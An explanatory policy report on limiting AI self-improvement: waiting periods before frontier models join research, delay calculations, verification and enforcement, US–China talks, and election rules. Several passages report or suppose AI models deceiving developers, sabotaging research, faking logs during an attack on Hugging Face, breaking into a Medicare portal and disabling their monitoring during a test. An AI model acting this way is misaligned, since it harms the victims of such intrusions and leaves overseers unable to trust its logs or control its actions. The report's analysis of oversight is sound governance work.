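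This rule would slow the work, and some developers would object that careful review is already a bottleneck. Supporters of a ban might reply that a bottleneck is useful if it keeps people in control, but they disagree about whether human approval is enough. If the main danger is that people stop making decisions, a law can allow a great deal of AI research as long as the approval is real. Even well-informed approval may not be enough if the danger is that progress becomes too fast for safety research and government to keep up. Amodei's proposed waiting period is aimed partly at this problem.

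## Would a waiting period slow self-improvement?

A waiting period would delay a new model's use in a company's research, so the law would not require anyone to judge whether people really control that research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation of the idea. Amodei sees recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum, from mundane uses of AI, such as writing code to filter training data, to full RSI. He wants the waiting period to draw a line between them, and compares it to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

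The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Until it ended, nobody could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A company could presumably still test the model, or sell it if other rules allowed. Safety and security research would probably be exempt, because the wait would cover only work that improves capabilities.

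### Anthropic's trial and its delayed model

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that safety and security work can continue, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

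Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the safety and security work was not good enough by January. Parekh reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to that work and more than 100 others are following. The company has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This delay affects only one model, whereas the 14-day wait would apply to every model that advances the frontier.

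Outsiders have little way to check either step. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. On 26 October, the prospectus for its share sale had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blogger accepts that Anthropic moved the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's evaluators inside the company might be able to confirm the change and see whether staff observe the 14 days.

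### A worked illustration

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a wait works, and is not a forecast. Suppose that each generation of models takes six months of work at today's research speed, and that each new model doubles the speed of research once the company starts using it. Without a wait, the first generation takes six months, the second three, and so on. The sixth arrives after:

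6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + 0.1875 ≈ 11.8 months

With a 90-day wait, counted as three months, the first generation still arrives after six months but cannot help with research until month 9. Older models keep working during the wait, so researchers work on the second generation at today's speed and finish half of it. The other half takes a month and a half at double speed, so the second generation arrives at month 10.5. The table continues the calculation.

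| Generation | Work begins (month) | Research speed compared with today | Finished (month) | Usable in research from (month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1× | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 1× for three months, then 2× | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2× | 13.5 | 16.5 |
| 4 | 13.5 | 4× | 15 | 18 |
| 5 | 15 | 4× | 16.5 | 19.5 |
| 6 | 16.5 | 8× | 17.25 | 20.25 |

The sixth generation arrives after about 17.3 months, less than five and a half months later than it would without a waiting period. The first five models each wait three months, but the total delay is shorter than those waits combined because research continues during them. While the developer builds the sixth generation, it uses the third for research, and the fourth and fifth are still waiting.

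If all capability research had to stop during each wait, the sixth generation would be delayed by the full 15 months, arriving after 11.8 + (5 × 3) = 26.8 months. The next table compares several rules, counting a month as 30 days.

| Rule | Sixth generation arrives (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 11.8 | — |
| 14 days, older models keep working | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| 60 days, older models keep working | 15.8 | 3.9 |
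| 90 days, older models keep working | 17.3 | 5.4 |
| Six months, older models keep working | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| Nine months, older models keep working | 23.3 | 11.4 |
| 14 days, all capability research stops | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| 90 days, all capability research stops | 26.8 | 15.0 |

The length of the wait matters less here than what older models may do during it. Stopping all capability research for 90 days delays the sixth generation more than a nine-month wait does if older models keep working. But a complete stop is much stricter than the rule Amodei proposes, because it would also stop researchers who weren't using AI.

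A more detailed calculation gives similar results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the proposal to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, compared with about 118 and 34 days in the illustration. They give the same explanation, that research continues with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The close match is partly luck, because the choice to end the illustration at the sixth generation was arbitrary.

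The results also depend on how much each model speeds up research. The illustration assumes that each model doubles the speed of research, and it leaves out the possibility that each improvement is harder to find than the last. If each generation made research only a fifth faster, the sixth generation would arrive after about 23.9 months without a wait and 26.4 months with a 90-day wait, a delay of two and a half months. A wait therefore has the largest effect when self-improvement is fast, which is when people would most need the time. AI Futures Project also considers this a political advantage, because people who doubt that self-improvement will be fast should expect the rule to cause little delay.

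### Is the wait too short?

Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is absurdly short. He supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond Anthropic's control. Even if all progress stopped during each wait, Anthropic would gain 84 days (6 × 14). It would gain less if older models kept working, which Anthropic's rule allows.

The longer statutory wait adds more delay, but still less than Amodei wants. In September, he argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time. In the illustration, only the 90-day stop to all capability research adds a year.

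A wait of this kind also allows research to keep speeding up. Andrew Yoon, head of research at the AI safety nonprofit CivAI, called the proposed waits "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating", according to Common Dreams (2026). The illustration supports his point, since even with a 90-day wait, the first generation takes six months and the sixth takes about three weeks.

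Amodei could reply that these are starting points. He calls the 14 days a "first small step", and an agency could lengthen the statutory wait if research sped up. He also has a competitive reason not to adopt the longer wait alone. According to Parekh, Amodei notes that the American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its position after a few long waits. Häggström rejects this reasoning because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay doing so whatever its competitors do. But if a less careful company took Anthropic's place, Anthropic's waiting might not delay the danger by much.

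The wait could also help protect against a model that has learned to deceive its developers. Such a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. AI Futures Project argues that keeping new models out of AI research postpones when they could do this. The wait also gives people time to find such a flaw before it can spread, though 14 days leaves little room for a thorough investigation.

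How long a wait is needed depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, and he wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. If he is right about the years, a waiting period of days would be too short.

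### What counts as a new model?

A company could avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that one point is not a significant increase. After ten such steps, the company would have a much more capable model and might never have had to wait. In the illustration, the sixth generation would then arrive after 11.8 months, the same as without the rule.

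Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that had already completed its wait, so that small gains would add up. They would also have to decide when training ends, because developers often keep training a finished model. Each further round could restart the wait or provide a way around it.

The effect also depends on whose models the law uses for comparison. If the wait applies only to a model that beats every other company's models, only the leader would wait. A competitor that reached the same level a month later could start using its model at once. Comparing each company's new model with its own older ones would avoid penalising the leader in this way.

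In August, AI Futures Project suggested a version that would let companies use a model for AI research only if its training had ended some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This requires no comparison of abilities, and a date is easier to check than a level of ability. The rule would apply to small improvements as well as large ones, but it would also keep harmless models out of research.

Even a good definition of a new model doesn't settle which research is off limits. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises the same question about a ban on self-improvement. A waiting period makes this easier in one respect, because a company unsure whether a task is off limits could give it to an older model. But during the wait, the company would still have to keep the new model away from anything that might count as capability research.

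### The exemption for safety research

Capability research could continue under the name of safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safety improvement, and it also produces a better research assistant. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two and regulators to find it very difficult to separate them, partly because the companies know much more about the work. Tech Trenches points out that under Anthropic's voluntary wait, the company itself decides which research counts as safety research.

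Without the exemption, safety staff could not use the newest model and would lose what may be their best tool for finding its flaws. Parekh reports that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding its 18,000 security issues. AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies found them too easy to exploit.

It also suggests a way to make exploiting the exemption less attractive. Companies would do their exempt safety research on a fixed share of their computing power, and would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this computing power to improve capabilities would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of published work, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models they build. Still,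 this arrangement seems better than asking an official to decide whether each experiment is really about safety.

### Who decides when the wait ends?

Critics also object to case-by-case approval in which a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape human control. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of being dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve, and dangerous work could then continue with official approval.

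Common Dreams, which names Nathan Sheffield as Westover's co-author, presents this as a criticism of Amodei's proposal. The criticism applies to Amodei's plans for blocking unsafe models, but much less to a fixed wait, since nobody has to prove anything for 90 days to pass. Westover favours a longer wait of six months as a stopgap. Alternatively, he suggests a ban on doing AI research with any model made after January 2026.

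The objection does apply to the agency's power to extend the wait. On day 90, officials would have to use the same unreliable tests to decide whether to let a model into research. They would face strong pressure to let the wait expire, particularly if a company's customers and investors were waiting. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, considers requiring tests before internal use more practical than banning self-improvement. But he too asks who would set the criteria.

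Legislators could reduce the problem by basing extensions on specific findings. If a model had disabled its monitoring during a test, for example, the wait could continue until the company explained why and fixed the cause. The agency would not have to decide whether the model was safe in general. But this would catch only the warning signs that legislators had thought of and testers could detect, so it would not fully answer Westover.

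A longer minimum wait would leave less to the agency's judgement, but it would delay safe models as much as dangerous ones. Westover himself warns that case-by-case approval might pause development for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. A very long fixed wait could have the same effect.

### Would only the obedient companies slow down?

A voluntary wait slows only the companies that choose to observe it. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that rules should avoid systematically putting cautious developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic's trial puts the company at such a disadvantage, though 14 days is probably short enough for it to bear. A voluntary wait long enough to matter would be a much greater disadvantage, which is a good argument for a statute that covers every American developer near the frontier.

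A statute would also have to cover other companies' use of a new model. Anthropic's promise applies only to its own research, so if it released a model during the waiting period, a competitor could use the model to improve its own systems while Anthropic's researchers could not. Read literally, Amodei's proposed law would prevent this, because it restricts what anyone may use the model for.

A dishonest company could still break the law and gain on the honest ones. Its engineers might describe a capability experiment as a security test, or use the new model to produce training data and store it until the wait was over. AI Futures Project says auditors would need to judge from a model's activity whether it was helping with AI research, and expects they could learn to do this with practice. The auditors would need access to the company's internal records, since a forbidden experiment might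 look like ordinary coding to anyone who saw only a small part of it.

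## Could limits on AI research be verified and enforced?

A company could secretly break a waiting period or most other limits on AI research. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping to a limit. A government checking its own companies can rely on courts, search warrants and the threat of prison. Rival governments have none of these powers over each other, and each will suspect the other's inspectors of trying to steal secrets. A verification method that is good enough for an American statute can therefore fail in a treaty with China.

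### Compute thresholds

The size of a training run is the easiest thing to check. An official who knows how many chips a company used, and for how long, can estimate the total number of operations (FLOP) without seeing the model. Nvidia's H200 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If a training run achieves 40% of that on average, each chip performs about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. The table uses these assumptions, and about 1.4 kilowatts of electricity per chip, to estimate the chips and power needed for several FLOP totals. Newer chips could do the same work with fewer units.

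| Total operations | Where the figure comes from | Hardware needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | A small experiment, for illustration | 1 chip for 29 days | 1.4 kilowatts |
| 10²³ | Cap on further training in MIRI's draft treaty | 32 chips for 90 days | 45 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act; Sanders–Casar bill | 3,200 chips for 90 days | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York laws | 32,000 chips for 90 days | 45 megawatts |
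| 10²⁷ | Hot Air's estimate for today's leading models | 320,000 chips for 90 days | 450 megawatts |

When European negotiators chose a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, very few models exceeded it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4 in 2025. The European threshold now covers companies well behind the frontier. The higher American threshold mainly covers the leading companies, but it is more likely to miss a capable, efficiently trained model.

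These totals also leave out the computing power that companies use to run finished models. This is a serious omission for limits on self-improvement, because thousands of agents can work on AI research without adding to any model's training total. Companies calculate the totals themselves, so a government would need its own information about the chips to check them.

### Why research is harder to check than training

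A run of 10²⁷ operations needs as much electricity as a city, so a company can't easily hide the site. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, cites public databases of the largest data centres and research on their cooling systems. But an experiment of 10²¹ operations fits on one chip. A company could run 10,000 such experiments, which together would reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, without any single run coming near it. Most of a frontier developer's research computing already goes to experiments.

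The result of an experiment is also easy to move. A better training algorithm may take a few pages to describe, and a researcher can carry it to another company or country from memory. Inspectors can seal or switch off a chip, but they can't take back an idea once people know it. Testing products on the market may not reveal the research either, because a company could use a model to do research for months and replace it without ever releasing it.

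In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt to the development of superintelligence would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power, because progress in one can offset a restriction on another. The paper lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, including reviews of training code, search warrants and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some are not ready to use, and Scher warns that others may turn out to be undesirable. The list is useful for many proposals because the paper leaves open which research a government should prohibit, but inspectors would need to know that before deciding whether a particular experiment was illegal.

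Many improvements in training bring most of their gains at large scale, so a secret discovery does limited harm until somebody uses it in a large training run. A government that can detect these runs may still catch a company whose experiments it missed. This protection weakens as training becomes more efficient and dangerous models need less hardware.

### Methods of verification

Verification would start with a chip registry. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key firms in the supply chain register their production facilities with a central verifier. Inspectors could then compare the chips in a data centre with the register. The paper also suggests pointing security cameras at the chips to show if anyone added, removed or tampered with them. Data centres already have cameras,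 so the hard part is persuading a country to let foreign inspectors watch the footage or install their own cameras.

A registry would catch a company that moved thousands of chips to an undeclared site, but it would miss chips sold before it began and chips from undeclared factories. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) considers checks that could be ready in about a year, including ways to confirm where a chip is and who is using it. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. But the timing doesn't show what the chip is doing, so a registered chip in an approved building could still run a forbidden experiment.

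Metering is meant to fill that gap by measuring the work itself. The simplest meters record electricity, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would combine them with continuous on-site inspection. Training a large model tends to keep thousands of chips busy, whereas customer demand rises and falls through the day, so meters could expose a big training run in a data centre that was supposed to serve customers. They would be much less useful for detecting research by agents, because an agent designing a training method and one repairing a customer's website both mostly generate text.

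More ambitious designs would record the data entering and leaving a data centre's clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device on the link between the clusters and the outside world. It would capture the traffic for later checking, in a way that neither the operator nor the inspector had to take on trust. The device would take fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the data. If the operator later handed over altered records, their fingerprints wouldn't match. This could help to detect somebody copying a model's weights out of the building or lying about what the model had produced. Work that stayed inside the cluster would be harder to see. The device is still a schematic design, so laws should not depend on it yet.

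Logs from training and use are more informative. They can record which model wrote a piece of code, what the researcher asked for and whether the result went into the next model. Enforcing a waiting period or a ban on unattended research depends on this information. Companies already keep such records, and Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs within days last summer. A domestic regulator could start using them as soon as a law gave it access.

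Companies control their own logs and could falsify them. AI agents sometimes control logs too, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of theirs during the attack on Hugging Face. Combining logs with meters would make falsification harder. If the meters showed that a company had used a million chip-hours and its logs accounted for only 700,000, inspectors would know that something was missing, though not what. Verification between countries is also difficult because neither the US nor China is likely to hand over logs detailed enough to prove that an experiment was legal, since a rival may be able to use them to repeat it.

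Resident inspectors could question engineers in person about the missing chip-hours, look at a screen, and notice when a team stops inviting them to meetings. Embedded evaluators already do some of this voluntarily. The idea has precedent in American law, since federal meat inspectors work inside private slaughterhouses and nuclear inspectors are based permanently at power plants. MIRI's draft would go further and require operators to switch hardware off, with inspectors watching, whenever other methods could not show that its use was permitted. But inspectors can't help at a site they don't know about, and few people have the expertise to follow frontier research. A government could start with a handful of companies fairly soon, but no agency has inspectors ready to do this in both the United States and China.

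Whistleblowers can reveal what the other methods miss. An employee may know that a "security test" was a capability experiment, or that the company has rented chips under another name. A whistleblower programme needs little new technology, but its results are unpredictable because a small, loyal team may keep a secret for years. It also works better in some countries than in others. California gives AI employees some protection, though it is narrow. A Chinese engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret project could be prosecuted for spying, and so might an American engineer who disclosed classified work.

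A domestic law could combine these methods now. Regulators could count a company's chips and check its logs against the count, and inspectors and employees could help explain any discrepancies. A company might still hide a few small experiments, but hiding an entire research programme would be much harder because it would need hundreds of people and a great deal of hardware. Penalties would deter companies only if regulators could impose them quickly, and an order to switch off a cluster would probably worry a frontier developer more than a $1 million fine.

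### Open-weight models

These measures work poorly once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download the model, remove its safeguards through further training and run it without the developer's knowledge. The developer has no logs of that use to hand over, and a regulator can't recall the copies. If a company published a new frontier model's weights on the day training finished, a waiting period would only affect people who chose to obey it or whom the government could monitor.

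How much this matters depends on how good the models are. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A few months later, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The two estimates are hard to reconcile because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and both predate most of the models of 2026. They are still reasonable evidence that the gap is months rather than years.

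American law could require a company to assess a model before publishing its weights, but it can't stop a Chinese company from publishing. Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). An American developer under a strict limit could use a Chinese open-weight model for research it isn't allowed to do with its own. A law could prohibit that by restricting the research rather than particular models. That law would be hard to enforce against a small group with rented chips, although the group would need far more hardware to turn its discoveries into a frontier model.

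### Would limits hand the lead to China?

Competition with China is a serious objection to limits on AI research. If only American companies have to slow down, Chinese companies may reach dangerous capabilities first, possibly with weaker safeguards. The limits would then have delayed the danger somewhat and moved it to a country where American regulators have no power. When asked about a pause, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know the answer because of China, asking, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Amodei shares the concern about China, even though he wants to slow down.

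One reply is that the United States could give up some of its lead over China, but a seven-month lead leaves little room for delay. In the invented example of waiting periods above, a 90-day wait delayed the sixth generation of models by 5.4 months. If Chinese developers kept to their own schedule, the American lead would shrink to about a month and a half. A 14-day wait would delay that generation by little more than one month, but it would also add only that much time for safety work.

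This calculation probably exaggerates the loss, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. Developers learn from one another's published methods, and some train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. If the leading models arrive later, some of the help that followers get from them will too. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to say how much of the lead would survive. The effect does suggest that any slowdown should come with better security, because a company that gave up several months of progress could then have its model weights stolen.

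Export controls are the other way to protect the lead. Bessent says the H200 is still the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence. At the rate used in the table, a Chinese developer would need to run about 320,000 H200s for three months to match the estimated computation used to train today's leading American models. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using better chips in data centres outside China. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

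How long the controls will hold is uncertain. Bessent thinks China's own chipmakers are "probably many years behind", and he reports few Chinese orders for the H200 as the country tries to build its own supply. Trump told reporters that if America does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). In the same week he suggested that China might buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years. According to KSL, former Republican senator Mitt Romney pointed out that the government had avoided safeguards to stay ahead of China while selling it the chips to catch up. If keeping the lead justifies leaving American companies unregulated, it should also justify strict controls on chips.

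But controls on chips don't stop Chinese researchers from finding better algorithms, and a shortage of hardware gives them a strong reason to look. The controls also make cooperation harder. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research quoted by CNA, thinks safety talks have probably become less likely since allegations that Nvidia chips were diverted to China.

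### Does China want limits too?

The competition argument is much weaker if the Chinese government also fears losing control of AI, because being first is of little use to a government that cannot control its model. At the White House in September, President Xi Jinping said the two countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control". The Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes an American official who took this as a sign of growing concern within China about whether either government could contain the technology.

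Chinese documents had raised the subject before. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's national cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, warned that AI might in future acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from people. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, came closer to addressing recursive self-improvement (RSI) when it listed "uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D" among the risks that developers should measure, alongside deception and self-replication. It proposed yellow lines for early warning and red lines that no model should cross. None of the models it tested had crossed a red line. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, had already endorsed the Beijing statement against AI that improves itself without human approval.

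These documents show that Chinese researchers and officials recognise the danger in much the same terms as Western ones, but not that Beijing would accept limits. The governance framework is guidance, and neither it nor the Shanghai document imposes a legal waiting period or a ban on automated research. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China's position was the same. Xi was more cautious in public, but he did not propose a specific limit on Chinese developers either.

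### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of a formal AI dialogue in the United States in September. After the summit, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence".

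If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a quick explanation through an incident channel might prevent Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by the American state. However, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't explain who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert. OpenAI took weeks to record its own agent's break-in at the Medicare portal. A government can't pass on a warning it hasn't received, so the channel's usefulness depends on laws that require companies to report such incidents.

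Bessent wanted the next talks to cover more. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Shared test methods would be a modest step towards verification, because two governments can't check a capability threshold if they measure capabilities differently. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri (2026) likewise argued that the dialogue should turn to what developers must do before releasing a system.

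Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day he told reporters, "President Xi and I agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". This was a change from seven weeks earlier, when he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. On the day of the meeting, he had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

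The most specific result concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement would not restrict a company's research in any case. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI but announced no breakthrough.

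Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an outcome by early December. The public results so far are a forum, a planned warning channel and some spoken promises. None of these limits model training or AI research, so inspectors would have nothing to verify yet.

### The INF Treaty

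Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries exchanged lists of the missiles and their locations, and inspectors from each visited the other's bases. Each also stationed inspectors outside a missile factory in the other country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what left it. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

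Several things that made this possible are missing for AI research. Both governments knew what the treaty banned because engineers can test a missile's range. There is no comparable definition of forbidden AI research. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which likens the monitoring of computing power to nuclear monitoring, cites the lack of universally accepted definitions as a reason to keep relying on human oversight. Missiles are also large objects that inspectors can count and destroy without disrupting civilian services, whereas a data centre used for forbidden experiments may serve hospitals at other times of day.

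A limit on very large training runs would resemble the treaty much more closely, since chips can be counted and the largest sites are hard to hide. It would still lack the political bargain behind the treaty. By 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both wanted to eliminate a whole class of weapons, whereas Trump and Xi both want their countries to lead in AI.

The treaty's inspections stopped in 2001, on the schedule the two sides had agreed. When the United States later accused Russia of building a new missile within the banned range, Russia denied it, and neither side had inspectors in place to settle the matter. The United States withdrew in 2019, partly because China had never been bound by the treaty and had built many such missiles.

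## Which uses of AI in elections would be restricted, and is that lawful?

Rules on AI in elections apply to anyone who can post a video or buy an advertisement, whereas limits on AI research would apply to a handful of companies. Many election rules are already in force. They restrict six main uses of AI, and the table gives one rule for each.

| Use of AI | Rule | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive deepfakes of candidates | Minnesota Statutes, section 609.771 | Makes it a crime to spread one knowingly in the 90 days before an election in order to influence voters |
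| Unlabelled synthetic advertising | California AB 2355 | Makes political committees state in an ad that AI generated or substantially altered it |
| AI voices in robocalls | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruling, February 2024 | Applies the existing limits on calls with artificial or recorded voices |
| Automated accounts posing as voters | California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019 | Bans using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about what it is |
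| Chatbots that advise people how to vote | Brazil's Resolution 23.755, March 2026 | Bars AI providers from recommending candidates, even if the user asks |
| AI in running elections | California Elections Code, section 3019 | Lets software compare signatures on postal ballots, but only officials can reject a ballot |

Few laws deal specifically with AI in running elections. California's rule guards against the main danger, that software wrongly stops someone from voting, by requiring two officials to each find beyond a reasonable doubt that the signatures differ before rejecting a ballot over its signature. General election law covers some other cases. With a few exceptions, such as deaths, the National Voter Registration Act bars states from systematically removing voters from the rolls in the 90 days before a federal election, whether a clerk or an AI system drew up the list. If a program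 wrongly flagged 1% of five million voters, officials would have 50,000 mistakes to find, and the 90 days give them time to find them before the election.

### Labels or bans?

Deepfakes can also be used to promote a candidate. Before Brazil's 2026 presidential campaign officially began, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro's party convention showed an AI-generated video of his father, the imprisoned former president Jair Bolsonaro. In it, the father asks supporters to receive his son "with open arms", according to Estado de Minas' *Eleições 2026* (2026). Whether such a video is legal depends heavily on the country.

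Minnesota's law covers only deepfakes made without the consent of the person depicted, so it would not apply if the father had agreed to the video. South Korea's law would apply if the party had used the video to campaign in the 90 days before an election. During that period, article 82-8 of the country's Public Official Election Act bans campaigning with AI-generated sound, images or video that people can hardly tell from reality, even if the material is labelled. Earlier in the campaign, such material is allowed if it is labelled. Breaking the 90-day ban can bring up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won.

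The Korean rule is easy to apply because officials don't have to decide whether a video misled anyone. But it forbids harmless uses too. In 2022 the winning presidential candidate's campaign answered voters' questions with an avatar called "AI Yoon", which everyone knew was artificial. A campaign could no longer use a realistic avatar like that in the last three months before an election.

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court, which writes detailed campaign rules as well as judging disputes, bans deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed. On 1 September 2026 it ruled five to two that a deepfake must be realistic enough to pass for true, and that the ban applies only to electoral propaganda. Último Segundo's *Eleições* (2026) reports that the judges then decided, four to three, that the Bolsonaro video was not early campaigning, because the convention was a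 closed event and streaming it on social media did not automatically turn the video into propaganda. This reading is generous, since a party can reach the same voters through a livestream as through an advertisement.

Other synthetic material is legal in Brazil if the campaign labels it. Under the Tribunal Superior Eleitoral's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026), the label must also name the technology used. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new synthetic content showing a candidate or public figure, even with a label. The resolution lets a judge reverse the burden of proof when the complainant would find it too hard to prove manipulation. Whoever published the content must then explain how AI contributed to it and show that the information is true.

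The European Union relies mainly on transparency. Since October 2025, Regulation 2024/900 has required every political advertisement, whether or not it was made with AI, to carry a label naming whoever paid for it. Advertisers may use personal data to target people online only with their explicit consent, and must disclose whether they used an AI system for the targeting. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover. Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertising in the EU in response, which avoided these duties and left smaller parties with fewer ways to reach voters. The AI Act separately requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for evident satire.

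The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence an election or people's votes as high-risk. These systems would still be allowed, but their makers would have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027. Tools that only help a campaign with its logistics are exempt because voters never see what they produce. A general-purpose chatbot may also fall outside the category if its maker never intended it to influence votes, although it might influence far more votes than a specialised campaign tool.

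### Chatbots and bots in Brazil's runoff

Brazil restricted chatbots more than any of these other jurisdictions. Its resolution forbids AI providers from ranking or recommending candidates, expressing an electoral preference, or favouring anyone indirectly through automated answers. Campaigns may not use chatbots that impersonate the candidate when talking to voters.

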